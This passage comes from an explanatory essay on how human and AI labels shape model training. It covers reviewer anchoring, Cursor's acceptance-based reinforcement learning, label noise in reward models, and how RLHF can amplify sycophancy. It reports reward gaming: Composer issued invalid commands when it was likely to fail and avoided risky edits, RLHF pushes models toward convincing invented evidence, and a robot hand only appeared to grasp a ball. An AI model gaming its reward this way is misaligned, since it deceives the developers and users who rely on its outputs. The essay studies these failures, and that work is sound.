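Working with a model sometimes makes people's diagnoses more accurate. In a randomised trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), students with a language model made more accurate diagnoses than either students alone or the model alone. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports that a model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that models with biased answers helped much less.

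Combining separate human and AI answers may also work better than having one party edit the other's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI systems made for more than 2,100 realistic cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and AI systems made different errors that cancelled out. A doctor who reads the AI's diagnosis first is likely to share more of its errors, which reduces this benefit.

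### The same mark from a colleague or an AI

A human colleague's suggestion can also sway people, so these experiments don't show how much of the effect depends on the suggestion coming from an AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*. Each teacher saw one exercise with five answers, a list showing which answers were correct, and a recommended mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others read that an AI system had. Each teacher then gave the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

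The recommended mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

In the harsh version, the average distance from 8 was 1.39 points when the mark was labeled as a colleague's and 1.59 when it was labeled as an AI's. If no teacher gave more than 8, the average marks were about 6.6 and 6.4. The raw difference is about 14% of the distance in the colleague group. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. Some teachers may think that four correct answers out of five deserve less than 8, but that cannot explain the difference between the groups, because the researchers assigned the labels at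 random.

In the lenient version, the average distance was 1.93 points for the colleague and 1.81 for the AI, which is not a significant difference. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.63 to +0.41 points, so there could still be an effect as large as the one in the harsh version.

The extra deference to harsh AI marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some of these subgroup estimates overlap with those for other teachers, so the differences are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that enthusiastic users of technology are the best at reviewing it.

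The reason the teachers deferred is less clear. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026). In the statistical analysis, the AI's perceived ability accounts for most of the effect. But teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They also gave these ratings only after choosing their marks.

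For a developer, the larger problem may be that teachers corrected only about half of the harsh error even when it came from a colleague. They had a list of the correct answers, which reviewers of AI outputs rarely have. Starting from a wrong number caused the larger error, and the AI label added a fairly small one.

### Pre-filled labels

Annotation projects often have a model label the data first and then ask people to confirm or change the result. Researchers call this pre-annotation. People see a line of suggested labels or a form with the model's choices already highlighted.

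*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared labels that people made with and without suggestions from an AI. Its main data set had 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Annotators tagged each quote with any of 20 themes that applied, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each quote without suggestions, and other groups of five saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text described as coming from an AI, or as highlighted choices.

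| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between GPT-4's labels and labels chosen by at least three of the five people | 40% | 81–87% |
| Overlap with labels chosen by all five | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's score when tested against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain text) |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The score is F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds, and has a maximum of 1. It rose from 0.47 to 0.79 only because the labels used as the answer key changed. When Llama 3.1 70B supplied the suggestions instead, its score also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79.

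The suggestions also changed what the quotes seemed to show. A majority found the theme "Basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 quotes without help, and in 19 with GPT-4's suggestions. A health department using the assisted labels might conclude that data mattered far more to people's vaccine decisions than one using the unassisted labels would.

Annotators with suggestions were more confident but no faster. They also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may have added to their time. Schroeder and colleagues tested crowdworkers on themes open to interpretation, so specialists or people doing more factual tasks may follow suggestions less often.

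The themes also have no independent ground truth, so the assisted labels could be better than the unassisted ones. A suggestion can remind people of something they overlooked. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, human annotators missed the hint in "This doesn't look vegetarian!" that the speaker is vegetarian, but a model caught it. However, all five people saw the same suggestion and could accept the same systematic error from it, so their agreement is no longer good evidence that a label is right.

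*WhoSaidIt* deals with this by showing the model's label only after the annotator has made a first judgement. The label therefore saves no time on that judgement, but the developer can see where the annotator and the model disagree and send those cases to an expert.

### Testing pre-filled answers against known ones

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online annotators a task with known answers. The annotators read tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table appeared below a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it and the question "Is this correct?" The researchers had written the values themselves to control the errors. They scored each person on seven tables, four with a wrong value and three with a right one.

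Annotators handled about two-thirds of these values correctly. They caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, both visible in the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that they had to apply the instructions' definitions to detect. For one table, the suggested value was right, but understanding why took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of annotators accepted it.

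Some annotators had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the rest only had to mark it as incorrect. Those who had to type rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other factors. A developer who asks for full corrections gets more useful labels from each rejection, but some reviewers will accept wrong answers to avoid the work.

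A bonus for the most accurate 10% of annotators made no clear difference, and neither did showing annotators three correct or three incorrect suggestions at the start. Attitudes to AI mattered more. People who were sceptical of AI and automation caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values.

That advantage may depend on the test, because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. If an AI is right 95% of the time, sceptics have many more right answers to reject by mistake, and they could end up with worse labels than the enthusiasts. Beck and colleagues also had no group that worked without suggestions, so their results show which reviewers do better with pre-filled answers but not whether reviewers should be given them.

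### What a click on "accept" records

Users of a finished product can supply labels without knowing it. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a feature called Tab that predicts the programmer's next edit and inserts it if the programmer presses the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so this produces far more labels than paid reviewers could.

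In a simplified version of the method, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the probability that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore pushes the model to make a suggestion when the probability of acceptance is above 25% and to make none otherwise. The real reward also depends on things such as the suggestion's length. The company releases an updated model to users and collects the data for the next update within about two hours.

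The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users made the same number of requests, the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions, which helps people concentrate.

The formula uses the probability that a user accepts a suggestion, not the probability that the suggestion is correct. Accepting a suggestion shows that the user wanted it in the file at that moment, but not that they read all of it, tested it or kept it. Programmers may accept a faulty line because it looks right or because fixing it is quicker than typing a new one. In Kaufman and colleagues' test, programmers approved half of the wrong assertions even though judging them was their only task. Someone who presses Tab in the middle of other work has probably checked less.

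A rejection is even harder to interpret. The suggestion may be wrong, or the programmer may have had another correct solution in mind. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of Cursor's method that records a rejection if the user does anything other than press Tab, or doesn't press it within ten seconds. If a user spent 15 seconds checking a good suggestion before accepting it, the system would first record a rejection.

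Developers can look at what happens after the click. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that edits by a new version of Composer, Cursor's agent for larger programming tasks, were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code than the previous version's, and that dissatisfied user replies were 3.13% less common. An edit that stays in the code has had more chances to fail, so that is better evidence of correctness than a click, though an edit with an undiscovered bug will stay too.

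Missing labels can also distort training. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it did not write. It learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit. The rate of edits began to fall, so the company changed the reward. The company had also been discarding records in which Composer issued an invalid command, and Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at the task. The company then began counting those records as failures.

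### Labels that people did not make

Developers sometimes replace human labels with a model's on purpose. For *Auto-Features* (2026), a data set of car features mentioned in adverts, the researchers had a language model re-label all 5,440 records in a verification set and compared each annotator's labels with the model's. They originally planned to remove only annotators who disagreed badly with both the model and other people, but no one met that condition. They then removed two who disagreed badly with the model alone, and replaced the labels on their 30 records with the model's.

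The researchers also read those records and found that both annotators had misunderstood the task. One had linked the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel. Replacing the human labels with the model's was probably an improvement, and it affected fewer than 1% of the records. But it raised the measured agreement between people and the model from 0.687 to 0.693, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of that rise was automatic, because the model's labels were now being compared with themselves for those 30 records.

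Other replacements happen without the developer's knowledge, as when the OpenAI contractors in Cox's September 2026 report used AI to do their work. One contractor said people lost their jobs for this "all the time". Another shared what appeared to be a termination letter and said they had "needed a little boost". Mercor, which supplies contractors to OpenAI, told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models and that it immediately removes people who break the rule. Futurism reported that a Mercor spokeswoman said the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI outputs.

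None of this shows how many labels came from AI. The companies rely on other contractors to detect AI use, and an internal document forbids those contractors to use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. They look instead for repeated words, certain punctuation habits and unusually fast work. Most of these signs appear only in written text, so they are absent when a contractor asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and clicks on that one.

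Labels based on an AI's answer could look unusually reliable, because contractors who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree with one another, and Dawid and Skene's method gives more weight to reviewers who agree with the majority. If the chatbot is the model in training or a closely related one, the developer may be paying people to repeat the model's own judgments about which output is best.

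Cox does not report that anyone dismissed the contractor who chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating outputs.

Simple arithmetic supports that doubt as long as few people do the same. Suppose honest reviewers pick the right answer in 75% of pairs with one right and one wrong answer. If 5% of reviewers choose at random, the overall figure falls to 73.75%. If that 5% always choose the answer they think is worse, and judge as well as everyone else, it falls to 72.5%. Dawid and Skene's method could even use a consistent saboteur's choices by reversing them, provided that most other reviewers are honest and reasonably accurate. Reversal would recover much less from someone who switches between sabotage and guessing, as this contractor did.

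## What does a model learn from wrong labels?

Random errors in the labels mostly make a model less sure which answers are better, while systematic errors can teach it to prefer worse ones.

### Random mistakes

Suppose that attentive reviewers would choose answer A over answer B with probability P, and that a random slip then reverses each recorded choice with probability e. The record can show A as the winner in two ways: the reviewer preferred A and made no slip, or preferred B and made one. Adding the two gives:

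observed rate = (1−e)P + e(1−P) = e + (1−2e)P

With P = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the observed rate is 0.74. In Bradley and Terry's formula, the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. Slips therefore reduce A's lead in the reward model from ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20 points, to ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05 points, which is less than half the original lead.

| True preference for A (P) | Gap with no flips | Gap with 20% flipped | Gap with 40% flipped |
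|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

The two answers keep their order as long as e, the share of choices flipped, is below one half. At one half, every observed rate is 50% and the labels contain no information. Below one half, large gaps shrink the most. With 20% of choices flipped, no gap can exceed ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, so a near-certain preference looks much like a strong one.

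This compression can change which answer the reward model scores higher if reviewers slip more often on some questions than on others. Suppose one reply has the right dose of a drug, worth 2.20 points, and another has the wrong dose but a slightly warmer tone, worth 0.41. If reviewers never slip when judging tone but slip 40% of the time on doses, the reward model learns a gap of 0.32 for the dose and 0.41 for the tone. It therefore scores the second reply higher, even though every slip was random.

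Random flips also make each label less informative. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) calculate in *Provably Robust DPO* that when a fraction e of choices is flipped, a training method that corrects for the flips needs roughly 1/(1−2e)² times as many labels as it would with no flips. That is about 2.8 times as many when 20% of choices are flipped, and 25 times as many when 40% are.

### Mistakes that favour one kind of answer

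If 60% of reviewers prefer a polished wrong answer to a plain right one, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, in favour of the wrong answer. With 100 labels, the 95% confidence interval for the wrong answer's share of the votes runs from about 50% to 70%, so a developer might still doubt the result. With 10,000 labels, it runs from 59% to 61%, which removes that doubt, but the best-fitting gap still favours the wrong answer.

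The flip formula also applies to this case. If attentive reviewers would always choose the right answer, e is 0.6 for this pair. Any e above one half reverses the order. When errors are systematic, e depends on what the answers contain, so it can exceed one half for one kind of answer and still be low on average.

A reward model also carries the mistake to answers nobody reviewed, because it learns from features of the text. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that if shifted labels consistently favour replies with certain words or conversational cues, the model may learn to score those cues higher. The shift need not be large to reverse the model's preference. Suppose reviewers normally have a 55% chance of choosing the right answer, but half of them are tired, and tiredness lowers that chance by 20 percentage points. The observed rate falls to 45%, and the fitted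 score gap moves from 0.20 in favour of the right answer to 0.20 against it.

Even reviewers' inconsistency may be biased in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues studied people's conflicting ratings of the same material and found that the inconsistencies tended towards permissive judgements of harm.

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) gave 60 simulated reviewers a shared bias to measure how strongly a model would absorb it. They took pairs of chatbot replies and signed each reply with a first name that suggested a gender and a race. The reviewers then voted on the pairs, with a preference for certain names strong enough to win about 70% of votes between otherwise equal replies. The researchers trained a model on these votes with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses no separate reward model. The model used the favoured and unfavoured kinds of name equally often before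 training, but gave the favoured kind a probability of 96% afterwards.

The model's bias was therefore stronger than the bias in the votes. DPO trains a model to favour higher-scoring replies, and one setting limits how far the model can move from its starting point. If that limit is loose, a modest bias in the labels can become an almost constant one in the model's replies.

### Wu's label-corruption experiment

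Wu also tested randomly flipped labels on real preference data, in the same paper as the swapped-choice experiment. The data came from HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations in which reviewers chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies, with 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected replies in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training pairs and left the test pairs unchanged.

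Wu trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion) as reward models on each version. Wu repeated each condition five times for the smaller model and three times for the larger to allow for chance differences between runs. Pairwise accuracy was the share of test pairs in which a model scored the chosen reply higher. The reward signal was the average gap between the two scores.

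Flipping labels weakened the signal much more than it reduced accuracy. According to a curve fitted to the results, flipping 16.3% of labels halved the average gap for the smaller model, and flipping 32.6% halved it for the larger. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. It fell to the level of guessing only at 50%, a drop of 17.4 points.

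The flip formula explains most of this pattern, since random flips shrink gaps without reversing them. But if a model fitted the flipped rates exactly, its gap for any one pair would halve at a flip rate of 25% or less, and the larger model withstood higher flip rates than that. Wu suggests that its greater capacity made it more robust. The two models also differ in design and training settings, so this comparison can't show that size was the reason.

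Wu's percentages include only the added flips, but Wu estimates that 10–15% of the original labels were already wrong. If two independent sources flip labels at rates e₁ and e₂, the combined error rate is e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁e₂, because flipping a wrong label corrects it. By that estimate, the smaller model's signal halved when about 23–26% of all labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at about 36–38%.

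A developer who tracks only accuracy can also miss many changes in the model's preferences. With 10% of labels flipped, the model's preference changed on about 11% of test pairs, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The model must therefore have switched away from the test label on about 6.1% of pairs and towards it on about 5.2%. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between training runs.

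As the labels got worse, the model became less confident in its judgments overall. The share of test pairs that it judged correctly with high confidence fell from 39% with the original labels to almost zero with 50% flipped, while confident mistakes did not increase. The model also relied more on length. The correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. At 50%, where the labels were pure noise, the scores still partly followed length, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

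### Close pairs and the choice among 64 answers

Wu also compared reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps (the clear pairs) with reversing those on the 30% with the smallest (the close pairs). Reversing the clear pairs left the signal largely intact, but reversing the close ones nearly destroyed it in both models. Reversing the close pairs changed the smaller model's preference on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as flipping half of all labels at random, while reversing the clear pairs changed it on 23%.

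Wu's explanation is that close pairs drive much of what a reward model learns. This is surprising because a flipped label on a clear pair contradicts the model more sharply. In the usual training formula, the gradient on the scores has a size of 0.95 for a flipped pair with a 3-point gap, compared with 0.5 for a pair with no gap. The explanation therefore needs its own test. If it holds, it is bad news for developers, because reviewers are also most likely to err on close pairs.

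To test whether a weaker signal leads to worse outputs, Wu had a language model write 64 replies to each of 200 prompts. A reward model picked the reply it scored highest from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored each pick. Choosing among 64 replies raised this score by 0.335 over taking a single reply when the labels were uncorrupted, but with half the labels flipped the gain was about zero, roughly the same as picking at random.

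With every corrupted reward model, the highest score still rose as the number of replies grew. The highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 8, even if the scores are random, so the rise isn't evidence that the replies are getting better. The judge in this test had its own errors because it learned from the original human labels, so the gain of 0.335 measures closeness to those labels, not to the ground truth.

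### Image models that learn human mistakes

Flipping labels at random shows how much noise a model can tolerate, but not whether it learns the particular mistakes people make. *HumanDec* (Hou, 2026) tested for this using images whose correct labels are known. The training data came from an earlier experiment in which people sorted distorted images into 16 categories, such as bear, dog and truck. That experiment had 84,523 responses to 18,080 images. On the images used for training, people were right only about 65% of the time.

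Hou trained two versions of each of four models that handle both images and text and have 3 to 4 billion parameters. One version learned the correct category, and the other learned the proportions in which people had chosen each category. If three people chose bear and one chose dog, for example, the second version's target was 75% bear and 25% dog. The training was otherwise the same. Hou held out one type of image at a time for testing (blurred images, noisy images or sketches) and ran each combination of model and held-out type three times, which made 36 comparisons (4 × 3 × 3).

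| Measure on the held-out images | Human choices better | Correct labels better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 | 22 | 12 |
| Predicting all human choices | 32 | 0 | 4 |
| Predicting which wrong category people chose | 36 | 0 | 0 |

Models trained on human choices were better at predicting people's mistakes than models trained on correct labels, but they were usually less accurate. Hou also trained two of the models with the responses to each image replaced by responses to a different image of the same category and distortion. The real responses gave better predictions in all 18 comparisons, so the models had learned something about which particular images mislead people, as well as general confusions such as mistaking bears for dogs.

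Hou then tested the models on a separate experiment, ImageNet16H, with new images and different observers. The models trained on correct labels predicted people's choices better overall in 29 of 36 comparisons, with no clear difference in the other 7. But when a person made a mistake, the models trained on human choices picked the same wrong category as the person 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more often. Part of what they learned about human error carried over, although the effect was small.

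Training on human labels doesn't always reduce accuracy. In a further test, Hou trained and tested the models within ImageNet16H, where people were right 78% of the time, and found no clear difference in accuracy in any of 12 comparisons. This may be because ImageNet16H has several responses per image and fewer mistakes, so the most common choice is usually right. The two data sets also differ in other ways, so the test can't confirm this explanation.

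### Correcting for a known flip rate

If a developer knows that slips reverse a share e of the choices, the flip formula can be run backwards:

P = (observed rate − e) / (1−2e)

An observed rate of 0.74 with e = 0.2 gives 0.54/0.6, or the original 0.9. Chowdhury and colleagues built this idea into DPO. A loss function measures how badly a model's prediction fits a label, and training tries to make the loss small. Let L(A) be the loss if the label says that A won, and L(B) the loss if it says that B won. When the record shows A as the winner, robust DPO uses this loss instead:

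corrected loss = [(1−e)L(A) − eL(B)] / (1−2e)

The second term allows for the chance that the record is wrong. Suppose A is better and the model gives it a probability of 0.9. The ordinary loss is −ln(0.9), or 0.105, for the right label and −ln(0.1), or 2.303, for the wrong one. With e = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.63 when the record is right and 3.04 when it is wrong. The record is right 80% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.63) + 0.2 × 3.04. Apart from rounding, this equals 0.105, the ordinary loss for the right label, so on average the model trains as if every record were right.

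Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by having a language model, GPT-2 Large, finish film reviews in a positive tone. A separate program rated the sentiment, and its ratings served as the ground truth. They flipped 40% of the preference pairs at random and trained the model for 1,000 steps. Its reviews scored 0.88 on average with ordinary DPO and 0.99 with robust DPO, as high as with unflipped data. The correction also helped when they trained a reward model first, raising the average from 0.78 to 0.94.

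The researchers set the flip rate in this test, but a developer working with real reviewers has to estimate it. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of wrong labels in public preference data sets between very low and nearly 50%. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several rates and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. But if the held-out labels come from the same reviewers, they contain the same systematic errors, and the best-scoring rate may be the one that trains the model to reproduce them.

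### When the flip rate varies

Correcting labels with a single error rate can do harm if reviewers make many more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Suppose mistakes flip the label on 5% of ordinary pairs and 80% of deceptive ones, and a fifth of all pairs are deceptive. The average flip rate is then 20%. For a deceptive pair in which attentive reviewers would choose the right answer 90% of the time, the observed rate of right answers is 0.26. Correcting it with e = 0.2 gives 0.06/0.6, or 0.10. The correction has raised the odds in favour of the wrong answer from about three to one to nine to one.

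Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in practice in *When Human Preferences Flip*. They flipped the labels on preference pairs based on features such as answer length, trained a small language model, and tested it on unflipped pairs. The table shows how often the model ranked the two answers correctly.

| Share of pairs flipped | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO with one flip rate | Flip rate estimated for each pair |
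|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

Robust DPO helped a little at 20% but did worse than both ordinary DPO and guessing at 40%. The last column shows Xu and colleagues' own method, which trains a second, simpler model to predict how likely each label is to be flipped. It lost almost no accuracy. However, it had access to the answers' lengths, which were among the features that determined the flips. If real reviewers err because they don't know a fact, answer length won't reveal those errors.

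Errors are also hard to predict from features because, as Ferrara and colleagues prove, votes alone cannot show whether a feature such as length makes answers better or merely appeals to every reviewer. Suppose one reviewer's votes favour long answers by 0.5 points and another's by 1.5. The votes establish that the second reviewer favours length by 1 point more than the first, but not how much length is worth. It may add no quality, in which case both reviewers overvalue it. The votes would fit equally well if length were worth 1 point, with the first reviewer undervaluing it by 0.5 points and the second overvaluing it by 0.5.

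Their own remedy, bias-adjusted DPO, gives each reviewer a separate bias score for a feature that the developer specifies in advance. In the test with signed replies, it removed 81–95% of the shift towards the favoured names. With real reviewers' choices from MultiPref, it removed about half of the extra length that ordinary DPO produced. The developer must still decide how often the finished model should show the feature, for example as often as the starting model did. This is easy to decide for names, because they have nothing to do with quality, but harder for length, because it is sometimes related to quality. The method also can't correct a bias that nobody has specified.

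### Cleaning suspect pairs

Developers can also look for wrong labels and remove or reverse them before training. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the human choices in HH-RLHF with the scores of eight leading reward models. All eight gave a higher score to the response the human had rejected on 7.1% of pairs, and between five and seven did so on another 18.7%.

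Some of these labels were plainly wrong. In one pair, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the reply suggesting they ask the dog what it needs beat one suggesting a bed and some toys. Yeh and colleagues had three people re-examine a sample of pairs. Where all eight models and most of the new reviewers disagreed with the original label, the label was clearly mistaken in 64% of cases. In others, both replies were bad or the choice was a matter of taste.

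They therefore reversed the labels that all eight models rejected, removed pairs about harmfulness where most models disagreed with the label, and kept the rest. GPT-4o judged the replies of a model trained on the revised data to be at least as good as those of a model trained on the original data for 77 of 100 prompts.

Cleaning the labels doesn't always help. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four data sets and scored each trained model's replies with a separate reward model. On one data set, 8 of the 13 methods lowered the score. The most consistent method, which removed every pair whose label disagreed with a majority of six reward models, raised the average score on all four. Reversing those labels instead was much worse. On another of the four, a safety data set, the average was 6.3 without cleaning, 8.5 after removal and 3.2 after reversal.

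Removing a suspect label is safer than reversing it, because the label isn't always backwards. Yeh and Li examined 50 suspect pairs and found that many had vague prompts and two poor replies, and that some were labeled correctly. Reversing a correct label adds an error, while removing it only loses some data.

Yeh and Li acknowledge that without ground truth they can't tell what share of the wrong labels each method caught. Another weakness is that AI models did both the cleaning and most of the judging. If the cleaning models and the judges favor the same kind of answer, cleaning will raise the scores whether or not the labels become more correct.

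The cleaning models may also share the reviewers' mistakes. Yeh and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on the data it is supposed to clean can overfit to the errors in that data, so they used models trained on other data. But those models also learned largely from preference data, all of which may share a bias towards polished answers.

Suppose that 60 of 1,000 pairs contain a polished wrong answer and a plain right one, and reviewers chose the wrong answer in 40 of them. The other 940 pairs contain 60 random labeling mistakes. The model used to clean the labels catches 48 of those mistakes, but it favors polished answers as much as the reviewers do. In the first 60 pairs, it removes only 4 of the 40 wrong labels, and it also removes 16 of the 20 right ones because they look like mistakes.

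The share of wrong labels in the whole data set falls from 10% to about 5%, but the polished wrong answer now wins 36 of the 40 remaining deceptive pairs, or 90%, up from 67%. A reward model that fitted these pairs exactly would put that answer ahead by 2.20 points instead of 0.69.

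## Does training on approval teach a model to look right?

Wrong labels distort a reward model's scores. Training then pushes the language model toward higher-scoring answers, and its answers become less and less like the ones reviewers judged. If some kind of wrong answer scores well, the model will produce more of it, even if it was so rare at first that reviewers hardly ever saw it.

### How a rare error becomes common

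Developers usually limit how far RLHF can move a model from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, build on a standard formula for the best a model can do under such a limit:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(b × score)

Here b is the optimisation pressure, or how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the original model. At b = 0, the model stays the same.

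Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer. Right answers in plain prose make up 90% and score 1. Answers with an obvious mistake make up 9% and score 0. The remaining 1% are wrong but include convincing invented evidence, and they score 3. By the Bradley-Terry formula, reviewers would choose a right answer over an obvious mistake 73% of the time, and a wrong answer with invented evidence over a right answer 88% of the time.

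| Optimisation pressure (b) | Right | Obvious mistake | Invented evidence | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 91.7% | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 89.4% | 3.3% | 7.3% | 1.11 |
| 2 | 61.7% | 0.8% | 37.4% | 1.74 |
| 3 | 18.2% | 0.1% | 81.7% | 2.63 |

A little training on approval removes obvious mistakes and makes the model slightly more accurate, but more training fills its output with invented evidence. The average score rises at every step, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress. The labels would also do little to reveal the problem, because only about 2% of random pairs from the original model contain exactly one answer with invented evidence.

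Shapira and colleagues prove when this happens. Under light pressure, a behaviour becomes more common if answers that show it score higher on average than answers that don't. Under heavy pressure, a few answers with very high scores can outweigh the average. In the example, light pressure makes wrong answers less common because they score only 0.3 on average, but the best wrong answers score higher than every right one.

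The same thing happens when a developer uses a reward model to pick the best of n answers instead of training the model. The reward model picks an answer with invented evidence whenever there is one, and the chance that at least one of the n answers contains it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for 10 answers, 47% for 64 and 95% for 300.

The formula only reweights answers that the original model might give, so training amplifies existing errors, and an error with zero probability stays at zero. However, real training only approximates the formula, and a large language model gives almost any answer some small probability.

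### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in British monetary policy in 1975. People usually quote Goodhart's law in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Approval may become a poor measure of quality once a model is trained to win it, even if it was a fair measure among answers that weren't written to win approval.

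Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the problem develops. They could not afford enough human labels, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human reviewers and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the scores it received from that model and from the gold model.

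At first both scores rose. Later the smaller model's score kept rising while the gold score fell. When the researchers picked the best of n answers, the gold score followed this curve:

gold score = d(α − βd)

The distance d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α sets how fast quality improves at the start, and β sets how fast the improvement turns into a loss. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and the gain is gone when d reaches 5. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall.

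Larger reward models and more labels generally led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point only stopped the optimisation earlier and did not raise the gold score the model could reach at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

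Simple random noise can't explain why the gold score fell. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then half of any gain in the score is a real gain in quality, so quality still rises, though by less than the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

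Later researchers found the same rise and fall with direct methods such as DPO, and found that combining several reward models reduces the damage. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of labels. In their simplified model, the average gain in true quality can't exceed:

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

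K is the allowed divergence from the original model (d² in the notation above), M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in quality between answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), allowing more divergence does not increase the possible gain and risks over-optimisation.

Labels therefore bring sharply diminishing returns. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ, a 37% increase for 500 times as many labels. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the reviewers. The best gains closely followed the square root of the logarithm of M. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm, which also implies diminishing returns, fitted about as well. The pattern held when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

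In both experiments, whatever the large reward model preferred counted as right by definition. The experiments therefore measure the errors that arise when a reward model copies its reviewers imperfectly, which more labels help reduce, but not the reviewers' own errors. Gao and colleagues name this omission as their main limitation. Their example is a robot hand in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 project that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Because this fooled the reviewers, more labels from the same people would have rewarded the same behavior.

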